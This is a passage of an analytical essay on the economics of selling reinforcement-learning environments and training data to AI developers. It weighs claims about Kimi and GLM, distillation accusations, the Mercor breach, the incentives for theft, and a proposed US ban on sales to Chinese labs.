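A leader's approval is good evidence that the software runs and that the grader is hard to fool, but much weaker evidence that the tasks are the right difficulty for someone else's model. ChinaTalk lists difficulty among the things that make an environment valuable to a particular buyer. In the lag model, when the leader retires a task at a 70% pass rate, a developer six and a half months behind would pass it about 15% of the time if r = 0.4, but only about 0.35% if r = 1. At the faster pace, a proven environment could be almost useless for the second developer's reinforcement learning at first.

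An interview in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* ("Who writes, sells and marks the questions for large models?") gives the best sign that one kind of product can lose value faster for some customers than for others. Yunzhong He, who works on training and evaluation at Scale AI, said that suppliers quickly collected most of the rubrics that were easy to get from experts. He said demand for rubrics that grade plain text answers dipped as developers turned to agents, but it remained large, partly because laboratories are at different levels.

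This is one person's impression, and he works for a company that sells such data. He was also talking about demand for a type of product, which includes new rubrics as well as old ones. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher in the same interview, thought developers still had far too few rubrics for work that depends on expert judgement. If so, demand may have held up simply because there were never enough rubrics.

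Raw material for tasks may keep its value longer than finished tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just for their private code, even though the start-ups' products may be worthless by then. Public models are unlikely to have been trained on this code, and it can supply many new tasks.

### Did bought environments improve Kimi and GLM?

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that they believed Surge was selling environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. They believed these environments had played "a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If they are right, trailing developers have already made large gains with environments from a company that also supplies the leaders.

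The sales are plausible. ChinaTalk cites both SemiAnalysis, which published Kourabi and Patel's article, and Forbes as sources for Surge's sales to Chinese developers, including these two. The effect on the models is harder to establish. Kourabi and Patel argue that when a company advertises that its model works better in PowerPoint or Excel, the improvement comes directly from more reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable guess about the type of training, but it doesn't show whose environments the developer used or how much worse the model would have been without them.

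Dagher has since cited the claim in his case for restricting sales. In the report that Townhall covers, the American advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy similarly argues that access to American training data has helped Chinese models compete with American ones. Neither strengthens the evidence, because neither compares a model trained with the bought material to one trained without it.

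There are at least two other explanations, and one is distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai and two other Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale, which means training their models on large numbers of Claude's answers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports the accusations, along with a former ByteDance researcher's remark that some laboratories copied Claude because they lacked chips and good data. The accusations don't prove that distillation happened or show how much either model gained from it, but distillation could produce the kind of improvement in office work that Kourabi and Patel describe.

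The other explanation is that the laboratories made their own environments. Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, said that the data they could buy was relatively poor and that building in-house was often better. Their researchers spend a meaningful amount of time doing so. This fits badly with the idea that bought environments made a huge difference, although quality varies so much across the market that each could be true of different products.

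The explanations also overlap. ChinaTalk points out that a developer that distils an American model benefits indirectly from the environments that trained it. Moonshot could therefore have gained from an American suite without having a copy of it.

A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with the bought environments and one without. Mercor has published a result that comes closer to this than anything known about Kimi or GLM. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Alibaba model. EconoTimes reports that the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

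That is a gain of about 0.67 units on the lag model's scale, or just under two months of progress at r = 0.4 and about three weeks at r = 1. This is only a rough guide because it treats an average over many tasks as the pass rate on one. The tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million at $200 to $2,000 each.

Mercor sells such tasks, so it has an interest in the result. The specialists prepared the tasks for this training, so the experiment is evidence that fresh tasks can help a trailing model. It doesn't test tasks that a stronger model has already learned to solve.

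### Trailing developers and supervised fine-tuning

Bought environments could also have helped Kimi and GLM through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without much reinforcement learning. The founder who told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories lean towards SFT added that "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix".

However, suppliers don't always know what their customers do with an environment. Another founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning and how much to produce examples for models to imitate.

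Kourabi and Patel's figures partly support the first founder. They described most Chinese laboratories as still early in scaling up reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team, they said, used only about 5% as much compute for post-training (which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) as for pre-training. But they thought Google had probably used an even smaller share for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a low share isn't limited to developers that are behind.

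The pattern also varies between companies. ChinaTalk reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from fine-tuning, while Mistral Large 4 made its largest gains through reinforcement learning. A shortage of computing power may push some developers towards fine-tuning. Z.ai may be one of them, based on Epoch AI's comparison of computing budgets, which calls it Zhipu.

This preference changes which environments are worth buying or stealing. Imitation doesn't depend on the pass rates of the developer's own model, so an environment that is much too hard for the developer to use in reinforcement learning can be useful immediately if a stronger model can solve its tasks.

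AI Under Heaven describes a meeting at which ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can keep narrowing the gap but is unlikely to take a developer past the leader. Training on a stolen archive of the owner's trajectories should have the same limit.

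### The Mercor breach

Mercor suffered a security breach in March 2026. Because Mercor makes training data for several leading developers, the breach is the closest known event to the theft of a suite of environments. Roko's Basilisk reports that Meta paused all its contracts with the company.

The breach and the pause are the best-established facts. What the attackers took is much less certain, because their own claims are unreliable. They benefit when people believe they have something valuable. Wired reported that it was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor much, and no known published account since then shows another developer training on it.

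Meta's pause doesn't show that the data was valuable, because Meta had good reason to pause in any case. If a supplier's systems are insecure, the next tasks a customer orders could leak too. A careful customer would stop sending work even if every exposed task were going to be obsolete in a month.

Mercor's later sales are no better a guide to lasting value. Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from a handful of model developers. Demand for Mercor's services clearly continued after the breach, but most of that money pays contractors, and developers would need new tasks whether or not the old ones had leaked.

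A supplier has instructions, rubrics and example solutions, and perhaps a record of what each customer asked for. It is less likely to have the developer's stored attempts and records of task difficulty. A thief who broke into a supplier might therefore learn what several leading laboratories were working on, which is sensitive for a while, but miss the stored attempts, which Sheng and colleagues' experiment suggests are very useful to a weaker model.

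### Buying compared with stealing

According to the report from Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, "what once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased". That is probably true of many environments, and a customer usually gets more than a thief would. Dagher describes laboratories training on the environments they have bought, finding out what the model still can't do, and returning to their suppliers for new simulated workplaces and better graders to fill the gaps.

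The table compares the two. It is partly inference, since nobody has published an account of a developer using a stolen suite.

| | Buyer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty graders and outdated software | Can ask the supplier for repairs | Has to find and repair the faults alone |
| Difficulty | Can order tasks that suit its own model | Gets tasks that suited the owner's model |
| New tasks | Can keep ordering them | Gets nothing made after the theft |
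| Exclusive and in-house environments | Can't normally buy them | May get them, if the copy comes from the owner |
| Difficulty records and stored attempts from the owner's training | Unlikely to get them | May get them, if the copy comes from the owner |
| Computing power for its own attempts | Has to pay for it | Has to pay for it |

Stealing 10,000 ordinary, openly sold tasks would save a thief $2 million to $20 million, minus the value of the support the thief goes without. Theft makes more sense for things that aren't for sale, such as an environment the owner built in-house. A rival would have to compare stealing it with the cost and delay of building its own.

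Trailing developers don't seem content with old environments when they have a choice. Roko's Basilisk describes Chinese laboratories meeting American suppliers at a machine learning conference in Seoul with their own lists of what they wanted. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Stolen environments would meet those needs only if their owner had worked on the same subjects recently enough.

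### If governments restricted sales

Dagher wants the American government to ban direct sales of training data and environments to listed Chinese developers, and to make suppliers check who their other customers are. He argues that a few American companies have skills that others can't easily replace. He doesn't discuss how long an environment stays valuable, although the effect of a ban depends heavily on that.

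If environments wear out in months, a ban would hurt Chinese developers quickly, because they would use up what they had already bought and have no American supplier to replace it. Dagher's observation that laboratories keep reordering suggests a short lifespan. If environments last for years, the developers could keep using the ones they have, and might be able to write new tasks for simulated software in particular. A ban would then have less effect at first, but each sale it prevented would matter for longer.

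Substitutes weaken the case for a ban in either situation. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, a developer will eventually be able to use a public model to make much of what it now buys. Kourabi and Patel also report that Chinese investors are trying to set up domestic suppliers that would charge less than Western ones. Dagher answers that even where China could reproduce the data, doing so would use its own scarce labour and computing power. A ban would then delay China by as long as that takes, which could still be worthwhile in a field where the leaders are only about six months ahead.

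A ban would also make theft more attractive. A Chinese laboratory that can order an environment for a few hundred thousand dollars, with repairs and new tasks to follow, has little reason to steal an old copy. If it could not buy one, the old copy would be worth what the laboratory would otherwise spend to build a replacement.
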